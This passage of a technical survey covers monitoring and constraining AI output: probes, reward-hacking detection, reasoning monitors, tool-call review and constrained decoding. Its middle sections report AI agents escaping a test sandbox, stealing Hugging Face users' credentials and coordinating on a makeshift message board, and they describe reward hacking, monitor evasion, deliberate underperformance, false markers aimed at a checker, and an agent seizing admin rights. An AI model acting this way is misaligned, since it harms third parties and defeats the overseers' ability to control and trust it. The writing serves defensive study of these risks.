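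These scores also treat refusals as the positive class, because refusals were rarer than harmful answers. Suppose 50 of 200 answers are refusals, and the probe finds them with 70% precision and 70% recall. It correctly labels 35 refusals and wrongly labels 15 harmful answers as refusals. An operator who stopped every answer not labeled a refusal would catch 135 of the 150 harmful answers, or 90%, and would interrupt 15 of the 50 refusals. The 90% catch rate is higher than the F1 of 70, but the test included no ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would interrupt those.

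Seven computer science graduate students also found the task hard. After reading the reasoning for 60 examples, they did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. Students who had seen those 100 examples with their labels did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe, even with the same 100 examples in its prompt.

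One reason is that harmful reasoning and harmful answers don't always occur together. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the instructions anyway. In other cases, a model worked through harmful material and then refused. A classifier that checks the reasoning for harmful content misclassifies both.

### How early the outcome is predictable

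To test how early the final answer could be predicted, Chan and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from there. They then trained probes to predict the answer that would follow the complete reasoning. Given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, the probes reached an F1 of roughly 50 to 60, even when the model had 50 more sentences to write. Given five sentences or fewer, their F1 fell to between 35 and 40 for the predictions made furthest ahead.

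Probes trained only on complete reasoning did even better when applied to partial reasoning. Their F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that the probes need about half the reasoning to predict reliably, and suggest that the model's decision to comply or refuse may be largely settled early.

The probe's starting score was 50, while random guessing scored 27 for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model in the 500-token test. Nearly half of the probe's eventual gain over guessing was therefore available before the model had written any reasoning. At that point the probe has only information from the request, so it may have learned which kinds of request this model usually refuses. That is useful to an operator, but it doesn't measure the model's deliberation. The steady rise in the score afterwards is better evidence that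 the reasoning adds information.

Chan and colleagues caution that the relationship may be correlational rather than causal. They studied only refusals, in models whose safety training had already eroded, so the results may not apply to a model that deceives its users.

### A direction for cheating

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, applies probes to agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire tested the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks and counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

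Those rates depend heavily on what the label covers. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising an evaluation. Honest programmers also wonder what hidden tests check. If the label covers such thoughts as well as dishonest actions, a probe can predict the label without predicting any action an operator would want to stop.

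The signal Goodfire found is a direction in the activations, calculated as a difference in means:

$$d = \bar{h}_{A} - \bar{h}_{B}$$

Here $\bar{h}_A$ is the average activation over one set of examples and $\bar{h}_B$ the average over a contrasting set, in this case simple synthetic pieces of code. A monitor can score a new activation $h$ by computing $d \cdot h$. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction $d$ would be (2, −1), and the toy activation (2, 1) from earlier would score 3.

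To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. The direction therefore seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the synthetic code.

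The same passages show that a monitor could raise false alarms, since the model was only reading about cheating. An agent might activate the direction just as strongly when it reviews a colleague's code for cheating or decides against a shortcut. The word "know" in Goodfire's title is also too strong for this evidence, because a model can represent cheating without applying the idea to its own behaviour.

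Goodfire says that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. To judge these claims, an operator would need results measured at a fixed false positive rate on honest runs. Precision alone would overstate how well the probes work, because cheating is so common that flagging every run would be correct 50% to 96% of the time.

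### A day's warning before a break-in

The best-known argument for reading a model's written reasoning comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

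The claim is plausible. The agents had reached the public internet by 8 July and collected Hugging Face users' credentials on 10 July, so there was suspicious activity to find. The report also describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI could search old reasoning to trace how this sort of cheating had increased during training.

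However, nobody ran the monitor during the incident. OpenAI revised and expanded it afterward, when its engineers already knew what they wanted it to catch. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also objects that a problem detectable in one agent's record may still go unnoticed among millions of records. To answer him, OpenAI would need to show how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged in the same week.

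Somebody also has to act on an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a shared software store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day.

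OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is fast enough to interrupt a break-in that takes days to develop, but far too slow to stop a single command that deletes a customer's files. OpenAI also says it is using significantly more computing power to read models' reasoning.

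### Shorter reasoning, less evidence

Eight days after that report came out, OpenAI published evidence that this kind of monitoring was getting harder. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, a second model acts as the monitor. It reads part of the record of a run and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed the result. OpenAI scores these answers using g-mean², the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that identifies 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

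Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions. Most of the drop in the reasoning-only scores came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning, but it remained in some tests. In one, OpenAI changed certain health questions in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol had described it more plainly as bypassing a rule.

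Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less well.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded against monitors that read only its reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions caught far more of the sabotage. Deliberate underperformance on a test was much harder to catch, since a faked failure can look like a real one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests where the model was told to evade, and that Astra violated security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The caveat about instructed evasion doesn't apply to the lower scores in the main tests, where nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

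The UK AI Security Institute's measurements, also in the OpenAI system card, suggest a cause. The institute estimated how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, using the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty. It estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without writing leaves less for a text monitor to read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave evidence.

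Activations exist whether or not the model writes anything, and OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions banned macros and Python scripts, but the model used Python anyway and added a variable to its code in which it claimed to have used no macro. Its written reasoning didn't mention a checker, but explanations from a natural language autoencoder described the variable as a marker meant for a checker.

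This is a good example of evidence missing from the reasoning, but weaker evidence of an invisible plan. The false variable was in the code, where a reviewer with the instructions could have spotted it. The autoencoder might also have inferred the motive from that code. According to The Decoder, the autoencoder's explanations get general themes right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time.

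### Holding an action until a check finishes

An agent that leaks the woman's phone number by email has to write the recipient and the message before anything is sent. The software can hold the complete tool call while another model reads it, then run it or block it. This check doesn't require predicting the agent's output, and it avoids a weakness of text buffers, which can release the start of a phone number before the rest arrives.

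OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode called auto-review that works this way. A second model reviews tool calls that need special permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Flagging most of them may be enough if blocking one step stops the attack, but these agents tried other routes when one failed.

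The delay depends on how many calls the software holds. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports the company's own figures for its commercial product, which screens agents' tool calls. The standard version reportedly caught 92.9% of serious failures without blocking any harmless calls, and added 3–5% to costs and 6–8% to running time. A cheaper version caught 88.4% and blocked under 1% of harmless calls. Even when the error rate per call is low, errors add up over a long session, just as per-token errors do over a long response.

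OpenAI's main monitor for Astra reads the reasoning, the actions and the conversation while the agent keeps working, and it can pause or end the session if it finds something serious. The agent doesn't have to wait, but the OpenAI system card acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. Early warning from the reasoning or the activations is more valuable here than in a system that holds every call for review, because it may be the only warning before the harm occurs.

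For some high-risk uses, Astra also has a monitor much closer to those in the earlier sections. When classifiers on its activations indicate that it may be about to write harmful content, the software stops showing text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A system could apply the same idea to actions by holding a pending command while a second model reads it.

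### A plan at the start or harm that builds up

An agent sometimes decides on a harmful action well before taking it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the audit described earlier when it decided to plant a bug and report it as a discovery. A monitor may be able to detect such a plan in the reasoning or activations as it forms, but must then retain the warning until the action occurs, perhaps hundreds of steps later. The monitor also has to distinguish the options the model considers from the one it chooses. For example, an agent that writes "I could read the answer key, but that would be cheating" has described a harmful plan and rejected it.

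In other runs, no harmful plan exists at the start. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local test site. The interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time. A probe on the original request is very unlikely to have detected a plan to take over the machine, because the agent tried this only after ordinary methods had failed.

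Even under greedy decoding, forecasts about an agent are limited because its next step depends on what its tools return, and that information comes from outside the model. Whether the agent above would break any rules depended partly on a missing button, which it hadn't yet looked for. A perfect forecast at the first step could only average over what the agent might find.

Task difficulty may be a useful warning sign. In the Hugging Face tests, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A monitor could apply closer checks after repeated failures, when an agent is more likely to look for a way around its limits.

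When harm builds up over several actions, the monitor has to compare the whole sequence, not just each call, with a record of what the agent has permission to do. At first, the agents on the message board used credentials that OpenAI had given them, in a software store they had permission to use. Later, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them, and agents in other tests could then use them. The full attack didn't appear in any one agent's reasoning or activations, so a monitor would have had to connect records from separate runs.

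That isn't always technically possible, because some requests to Astra through OpenAI's programming interface don't include a lasting identifier for the conversation. The OpenAI system card says the monitor still checks these requests, but it can't join them into a single history or automatically pause the conversation. A customer's own software could keep that history and hold the next action, since it receives every tool call before running it.

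## What do constraints such as constrained beam search guarantee?

The monitors described so far all estimate whether text is harmful or soon will be, and an estimate can be wrong. A decoding constraint is instead a rule that the software enforces each time it picks a token, so no prompt can make the output break it. Writing a rule against harmful text is hard because harm depends mostly on what the text means, whereas the software can check characters and words exactly.

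### Masking

The simplest constraint is a mask, a list with a 1 for every token the rule allows and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, multiply the model's probabilities by the mask and sample from what is left. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new probabilities are

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{m_i \, p_i}{\sum_j m_j \, p_j}$$

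where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ and $m_i$ is its entry in the mask.

After "You can reach her at", the made-up probabilities from earlier were 0.40 for "the", 0.25 for "her", 0.15 for tokens that begin a phone number and 0.20 for everything else. Masking the phone-number tokens prevents a number from beginning at this step. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.85, and dividing each by that total gives 0.47 for "the", 0.29 for "her" and 0.24 for everything else. The software then needs a new mask for the next step, because the model could still begin a number later, such as after "her mobile".

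To ban a string longer than one token, the software has to track how much of it the model has already written. Suppose an operator wants to block "555-0134", and each character is one token. Masking every digit would also block the switchboard number, so the software masks "4" only after "555-013". The exact number never appears, but the user still sees its first seven characters. The model will probably then finish with a different digit, which may produce a stranger's number. The Spanish engineer received unwanted calls because of this kind of mistake.

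### Ordinary beam search

Greedy decoding and sampling each extend a single text, while beam search extends several at once to look for the most probable text overall. At each step, it extends each text by every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by probability, and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the beam size.

With a beam size of two, the search keeps "the" (0.40) and "her" (0.25) after the first step. The table shows the most probable extensions at the second step, with invented probabilities.

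| Text after "You can reach her at" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| her mobile | 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.150 |
| the office | 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.120 |
| the number | 0.40 × 0.20 | 0.080 |
| her office | 0.25 × 0.30 | 0.075 |

The search keeps "her mobile" and "the office" and drops the rest. Greedy decoding would have picked "the" first and then produced "the office", which is less probable than "her mobile". Beam search finds more probable text, but here that text is also more harmful, so the method needs a constraint to be useful for safety.

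### Making words appear

Constrained beam search began as a way to make a model's output include particular words. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) used it to caption pictures of objects that the captioning model had never seen in training. A separate program supplied tags for each picture, and the search forced those tags into the caption.

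Checking for the words at the end doesn't work well, because a required word may be so improbable that no text containing it survives in the beam. Demanding the words at every step is impossible, because a caption has to start somewhere. Anderson and colleagues instead track progress with a finite-state machine, a set of states with a rule for which state each new word leads to. In their example, a caption must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". The machine has four states:

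- state 0, neither requirement met
- state 1, only the chair requirement met
- state 2, only the desk requirement met
- state 3, both met

Each state has its own beam. The search starts with an empty text in state 0. Adding "a" leaves the text in state 0, and adding "chair" moves it to state 1, where it is compared only with other texts that contain "chair" but not "desk". A single beam might have dropped it in favor of more probable texts that contain neither word. The search stops when a finished text in state 3 is more probable than every unfinished text.

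Constrained beam search guarantees that the returned caption contains the required words. It doesn't guarantee the most probable such caption, because each beam still discards partial captions that might have led to a more probable one. The caption can also be factually wrong, because the search forces the required words to appear whatever the picture shows. For example, given the tags "pink", "tennis", "crowd" and "ball", the system wrote "A crowd of people standing around a pink tennis ball".

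The number of states doubles with each requirement, because the machine has to record which ones have been met. With one beam per state, $C$ requirements need $2^C$ beams. Accepting synonyms for a required word adds no states. Anderson and colleagues never needed more than four requirements.

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, worked on machine translation, where a user might insist on certain terms. Each text keeps a record of which required phrases it has covered, so that it can't use one twice, but the search groups texts only by how many required tokens they contain. Their beams form a grid, with one column for each step and one row for each count. If an answer must include "switchboard" and "office hours", there are three required tokens (counting each word as one) and four rows, from 0 to 3. At each step, a text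 can grow in one of three ways:

1. It takes a token from the model's own predictions and stays in its row.
2. It starts a required phrase and moves up a row.
3. It continues a required phrase and moves up a row.

When a text ends with "office" as the start of the phrase, the next word must be "hours". The final answer comes from the top row.

Grouping by count takes less computation, but it puts texts that already contain an easy word in the same beam as texts that contain a hard one, and those with the easy word usually rank higher. In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) confirmed on two tasks that grid beam search puts the easy words first and leaves the hard ones to the end, while the state-machine method doesn't. Their corrected version removes this bias and finds more probable texts, and the number of model runs still grows only in proportion to the number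 of constraints.

In *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, Post and Vilar (2018) divide the slots of one fixed-size beam among the rows. The candidates at each step are the most probable extensions overall, plus every current text extended separately by each required token it still lacks and by its single most probable next token. If a row has too few candidates to fill its slots, the spare slots go to neighbouring rows. A text can't end until it contains everything required.

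The table shows how many texts each method keeps at each step when the beam size is 10 and every required word is a single token.

| Method | Formula | 4 required words | 10 required words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Constrained beam search | 10 × 2^C | 160 | 10,240 |
| Grid beam search | 10 × (C + 1) | 50 | 110 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a fixed beam, Post and Vilar's method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many words it had to include, roughly three times as long as unconstrained decoding. Small beams hurt translation quality. With a beam of 5 and four randomly chosen words to include, the method still included all the words, but the translations scored lower than those from unconstrained decoding.

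### Keeping words out

Safety rules mostly ban words, which is easier to enforce than requiring them. Every text starts out compliant and a violation can't be undone, so the search can drop any text that contains a banned word. It doesn't need a separate beam for each combination of bans.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) handles both kinds of rule together. The operator writes a list of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause contains one or more alternatives. For the phone example, the list might be ("office" or "switchboard") and (not "mobile"). A clause such as (not "Anna" or not "mobile") would allow either word but not both. At any point in a text, each clause is in one of four states.

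| State | Example | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet so far | "office" or "switchboard", before either appears | Yes |
| Met for good | "office" or "switchboard", after "office" appears | No |
| Met so far | not "mobile", before "mobile" appears | Yes |
| Broken for good | not "mobile", after "mobile" appears | No |

At each step, the search discards every candidate that has permanently broken a clause. It then removes candidates that rank low on probability or on the number of clauses met. It groups the remaining candidates by which clauses they have permanently met, and fills the beam by taking the best from each group in turn. Grouping by which clauses are met, not just how many, protects candidates that meet a difficult word requirement early. A candidate also gets a small bonus for being partway through a required phrase. The search runs the model as many times as ordinary beam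 search does.

The search discards any text that contains a banned phrase, but it doesn't guarantee that every required phrase will appear. It returns the best text among those that meet the most clauses, which may not be all of them. On a task where each sentence had to use several given concepts, the output covered 96.0% to 98.7% of the concepts, depending on the model. Ordinary beam search covered 82.2% to 95.0% with models trained for the task.

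Lu and colleagues also mention that researchers make a model paraphrase a sentence by banning the words of the original. This works because the model can express the same meaning in other words, which should worry anyone who wants to ban words for safety.

### Decoding under a grammar

A regular expression (a pattern for strings of characters) can describe "any phone number", and a formal grammar can describe "valid JSON" (a standard format for passing data between programs). A list of words can't describe either.

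Willard and Louf turn a regular expression into a finite-state machine that reads characters. One of their examples allows only decimal numbers and has a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the software masks "A". If the model picks ".2", the software also masks "." and ".2", because a number can't have two decimal points, and only "42" and "1" remain available. If the model picks "1", every token except "A" remains available.

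A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each one at every step is slow. Willard and Louf do this work in advance by running every token from every state of the machine and storing the tokens that fit. During generation, the software looks up the current state, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with the vocabulary. The stored table must also leave out tokens that lead to a dead state, because the model could never finish correctly from there. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a dead state as one with no path to an accepted string.

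JSON allows brackets inside brackets to any depth, which a finite number of states can't track. For such grammars, the software adds a stack that records which brackets are still open. This complicates the preparation, but *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports an algorithm that does it 17.71 times faster than existing approaches.

These constraints guarantee that every finished output is a string the rule allows. For this to hold, the model must finish before it reaches its length limit, because a mask ensures only that the text so far can still be completed. The software must also be correct, and Park, Zhou and D'Antoni found that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

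### What a rule about form leaves out

Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, an old and small model, what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it rambled about 1895. When they restricted its output to "19" followed by two digits, it answered 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928, so the constraint fixed the answer's format but didn't make it correct.

The same gap lets harmful content through. With digits masked, the assistant can still write the number in words or Roman numerals, or say which page of the court filing contains it. An operator can ban each of these as it comes up, but every new ban also blocks harmless text, and the user can ask for an encoding the operator hasn't banned.

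An operator gets much stronger protection by listing the complete answers the model can give, such as the switchboard number and a refusal, instead of listing what it can't output. A person can check the meaning of each answer in advance, so here a rule about form does control meaning. However, the assistant can no longer answer anything else.

A model restricted to a short list of answers can still leak information over several turns. If it can only answer "yes" or "no", a user can ask whether the first digit of a seven-digit number is above 4, then keep narrowing it down. Seven digits have ten million possible values, so 24 truthful answers are enough to identify the number, and each answer satisfies the constraint.

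### How masking distorts the output

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of permitted texts. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the model writes a forbidden word with probability 0.99 and a permitted word with probability 0.01. After B, it always writes a permitted word.

In 1,000 unconstrained runs, 891 would contain the forbidden word, 9 would start with A and end with the permitted word, and 100 would start with B. Discarding the 891 leaves 109 runs, so a permitted text is much more likely to start with B than with A.

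With masking, by contrast, both A and B are allowed as first tokens, so the software doesn't change their probabilities, and 90% of runs start with A. At the second step, the mask removes the forbidden word, and the permitted word's probability rises from 0.01 to 1.

| Text | Unconstrained model | With masking | Unconstrained, keeping only permitted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the forbidden word | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
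| A, then the permitted word | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| B, then the permitted word | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

If the model gave the permitted word a probability of only 0.01 after A, it writes "A, then the permitted word" 100 times as often with the mask as without it. That ending may well be false or clumsy, like the wrong last digit after "555-013".

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified this problem and set a target for solving it. The output should follow the last column of the table, so that permitted texts keep the same relative probabilities as in the unconstrained model. To achieve this one token at a time, the software has to choose each token with probability

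$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \; c(w_{\leq i})$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability for token $w_i$ after the earlier tokens $w_{<i}$. The factor $c(w_{\leq i})$ is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from $w_{\leq i}$, would finish with a permitted text. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. The weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which gives A its correct share of 8.3%. Ordinary masking amounts to setting $c$ to 1 whenever a permitted ending exists, however unlikely.

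If a judge scores text 1 when it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, this factor $c$ is 1 minus the future risk, so a good forecast of that risk could in principle correct the distortion.

Park and colleagues showed this distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1, which it gets right about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allows any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among strings starting with 0. The model picks 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. Only 30% of the constrained strings ended in 1, even though the grammar allowed eight correct answers.

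Their correction, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), estimates $c$ from repeated samples. It starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it adds up the probability that the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimate of $c$ for those prefixes. In the A and B example, after one sample that starts with A, ASAp would find that 99% of the probability after A is forbidden, and the next sample would have only an 8.3% chance of starting with A.

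Real grammars have far more branches. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking produced 363 correct samples and ASAp produced 69. In some cases, ASAp's estimates had barely improved after 2,000 samples. That might be acceptable for generating a program's test cases, but a chatbot's first answer has to be right.

Later work tries to reduce the computation needed for the correction. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp with methods that maintain a population of drafts or repeatedly revise one draft, all of which need extra generation. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) instead trains a small correction for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained completions. *GrammarRL* (2026) shifts the computation to training the model itself. On two tasks, the trained model beat methods that generated ten drafts per answer.

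Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking avoids distortion only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. They measured the distortion as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance is 0.82 in the A and B example. For Qwen3-8B choosing among small sets of valid JSON strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, an extreme case because the unconstrained model would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

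Calculating $c$ exactly for a general grammar is a counting problem with no known efficient solution. Nie and colleagues tested a shortcut that looks one token ahead. It reduced throughput by less than 1%, but in another bracket test it only cut the distance from 0.418 to 0.359, and it could worsen the distortion on JSON.

### What constraints cost in practice

A distorted distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and separated the effect of the mask from that of requesting the format. The table gives average results for six open models on maths, science and logic questions.

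| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced by a mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The request alone caused most of the loss, and the mask caused another 1.6 points. Some answers were still invalid with the mask, perhaps because they hit the length limit before they were complete.

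Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

Three recent closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points of accuracy on maths questions when a mask enforced an XML grammar. Its output was valid XML, but it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think the model's training for structured output covered only JSON. *Lost in Space* (2025) reports that subtle differences in the format a grammar requires also affect results, especially for small models.

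These studies concern rules about presentation, which affect every answer, while a ban on a particular string affects only some. Masking and ordinary sampling behave identically until the model would have picked a masked token, so if that happens in 1% of runs, at most 1% of outputs change. When violations are this rare, an operator can also avoid the distortion by discarding any complete response that breaks the rule and generating another. This takes 1.01 attempts on average, compared with about nine in the A and B example, but the operator must hold back each response until it is finished.

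Masking itself usually adds little delay because it is mostly a table lookup. A grammar can speed up generation when it allows only one continuation, such as a closing quotation mark. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) uses the grammar to fill in these continuations without waiting for the model's choice, though this changes the output distribution again.

### Constraints and internal monitors compared

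| | Decoding constraint | Internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Finished output always obeys the formal rule | None, only measured error rates |
| Coverage of meaning | Only as far as the rule's wording captures it | Can cover paraphrases, if training data did |
| Delay | Small for masks, about threefold for dynamic beam allocation | 0.2% to 2.3% in the tests of SingProbe and AERIC |
| Access needed | Next-token probabilities, or a provider that applies the rule | Activations |
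| Effect on harmless text | Blocks whatever breaks the rule, and may distort the rest | Interrupts some harmless answers, leaves others unchanged |

The guarantee matters most against a determined attacker. Someone who keeps rewording a request may eventually find a version that a probe scores as harmless, but no rewording can make the model output a masked token. The attacker can instead try to get the same content in a permitted form, such as a phone number spelled out in words. A monitor might catch this, because the model may have similar activations whether it writes the number in words or digits, but that needs testing on examples of both.

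The two methods also fail differently on harmless text. A mask on digits blocks the switchboard number every time, and the operator can predict this by reading the rule. A monitor may allow the number in one conversation and stop it in the next, and it is hard to find out why. But an operator can adjust a monitor's threshold gradually, while a string either matches a rule or doesn't.

Access to constraints has improved. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that customers of services such as OpenAI's couldn't use the technique because those services didn't reveal the probabilities. Providers now apply some constraints themselves. Lee and colleagues used these options in their tests, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast offered them only for JSON. Customers of these services can therefore enforce an answer's structure but can't necessarily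 ban a phrase, and they still can't read activations.

Constraints work best where an operator can list every acceptable value, as with some parts of an agent's tool calls. If an agent may email only five colleagues, a grammar can limit the recipient field to their addresses, and no prompt can make the agent email anyone else. But the body of the email is free text, so the agent could still include the woman's mobile number. Preventing that requires a check that can recognise what information the message discloses.

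## What can a system do once the alarm sounds?

The software around the model has to respond to an alarm by changing what the user gets. The options differ most when the alarm is false. Suppose the assistant has written "You can reach her at" and is about to give the switchboard number, but the monitor misclassifies it as a private number.

| Response to the alarm | What the user sees after this mistake |
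|---|---|
| Stop and refuse | The sentence breaks off and a refusal follows |
| Hold the text and check again | A pause, then the switchboard number |
| Go back and resample | A pause, then another answer, with or without the number |
| Steer the activations | An answer that turns vague or declines |
| Reweight the next tokens | A fluent answer without the number, and no sign of an omission |

A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or complain. If the software quietly changes the answer instead, the user may never learn that the number was available.

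### Stopping and refusing

Zhao and colleagues tested a system in which one failed check ends the response and the user gets a fixed refusal message. They note that light post-processing could soften this.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, have the model write a refusal that fits the request. Their predictor of unsafe answers runs after the model has written three tokens. If it puts the risk above 0.5, the software replaces the output matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into token scores:

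$$P(\text{next token}) = \begin{cases} \text{softmax}(T_R h_L) & \text{if } p_{\text{unsafe}} > 0.5 \\ \text{softmax}(T h_L) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the ordinary output matrix and $T_R$ is the "refusal head", which Han and colleagues trained on refusals with explanations that GPT-4 wrote. Everything below the output matrix stays the same, so the software can keep its stored activations.

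The table gives scores before and after adding SafeSwitch. SORRY-Bench counts the harmful requests that the model answers. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and AlpacaEval tests the model on ordinary instructions. Higher scores are better on XSTest and AlpacaEval.

| Model | SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 73.5 → 62.5 | 32.6 → 30.6 |
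| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 70.5 → 61.5 | 37.9 → 34.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 74.0 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 27.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 79.0 → 55.5 | 37.7 → 32.2 |

Ordinary answers get slightly worse, and answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous get much worse. Still, the predictor prevents most of the damage the refusal head would do if it were always on. In that setting, Llama's XSTest score fell to 36.5 and its AlpacaEval score to 17.2.

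The drop in harmful answers is partly due to the refusal head's training data, which included requests from both SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, another safety benchmark. With a head trained only on TrustLLM, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, about half the original rate. That result is a better guide to how the method would perform on unfamiliar requests.

SafeSwitch also raised the share of Llama's refusals that gave a reason or a suggestion from 33% to 70%. After a mistaken alarm, the user at least learns why the system refused.

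### Checking again

An operator can also respond to the alarm with a closer check, as Anthropic does when its probe passes an exchange to a text classifier. In *FreoStream*, Wang and colleagues use a verifier that predicts how the text is likely to continue and reasons about whether that would be safe. The software blocks the response only if the verifier confirms the alarm. This second check is useful when a safe passage looks harmful partway through, such as advice on preventing overdoses that has only reached the words "how to overdose."

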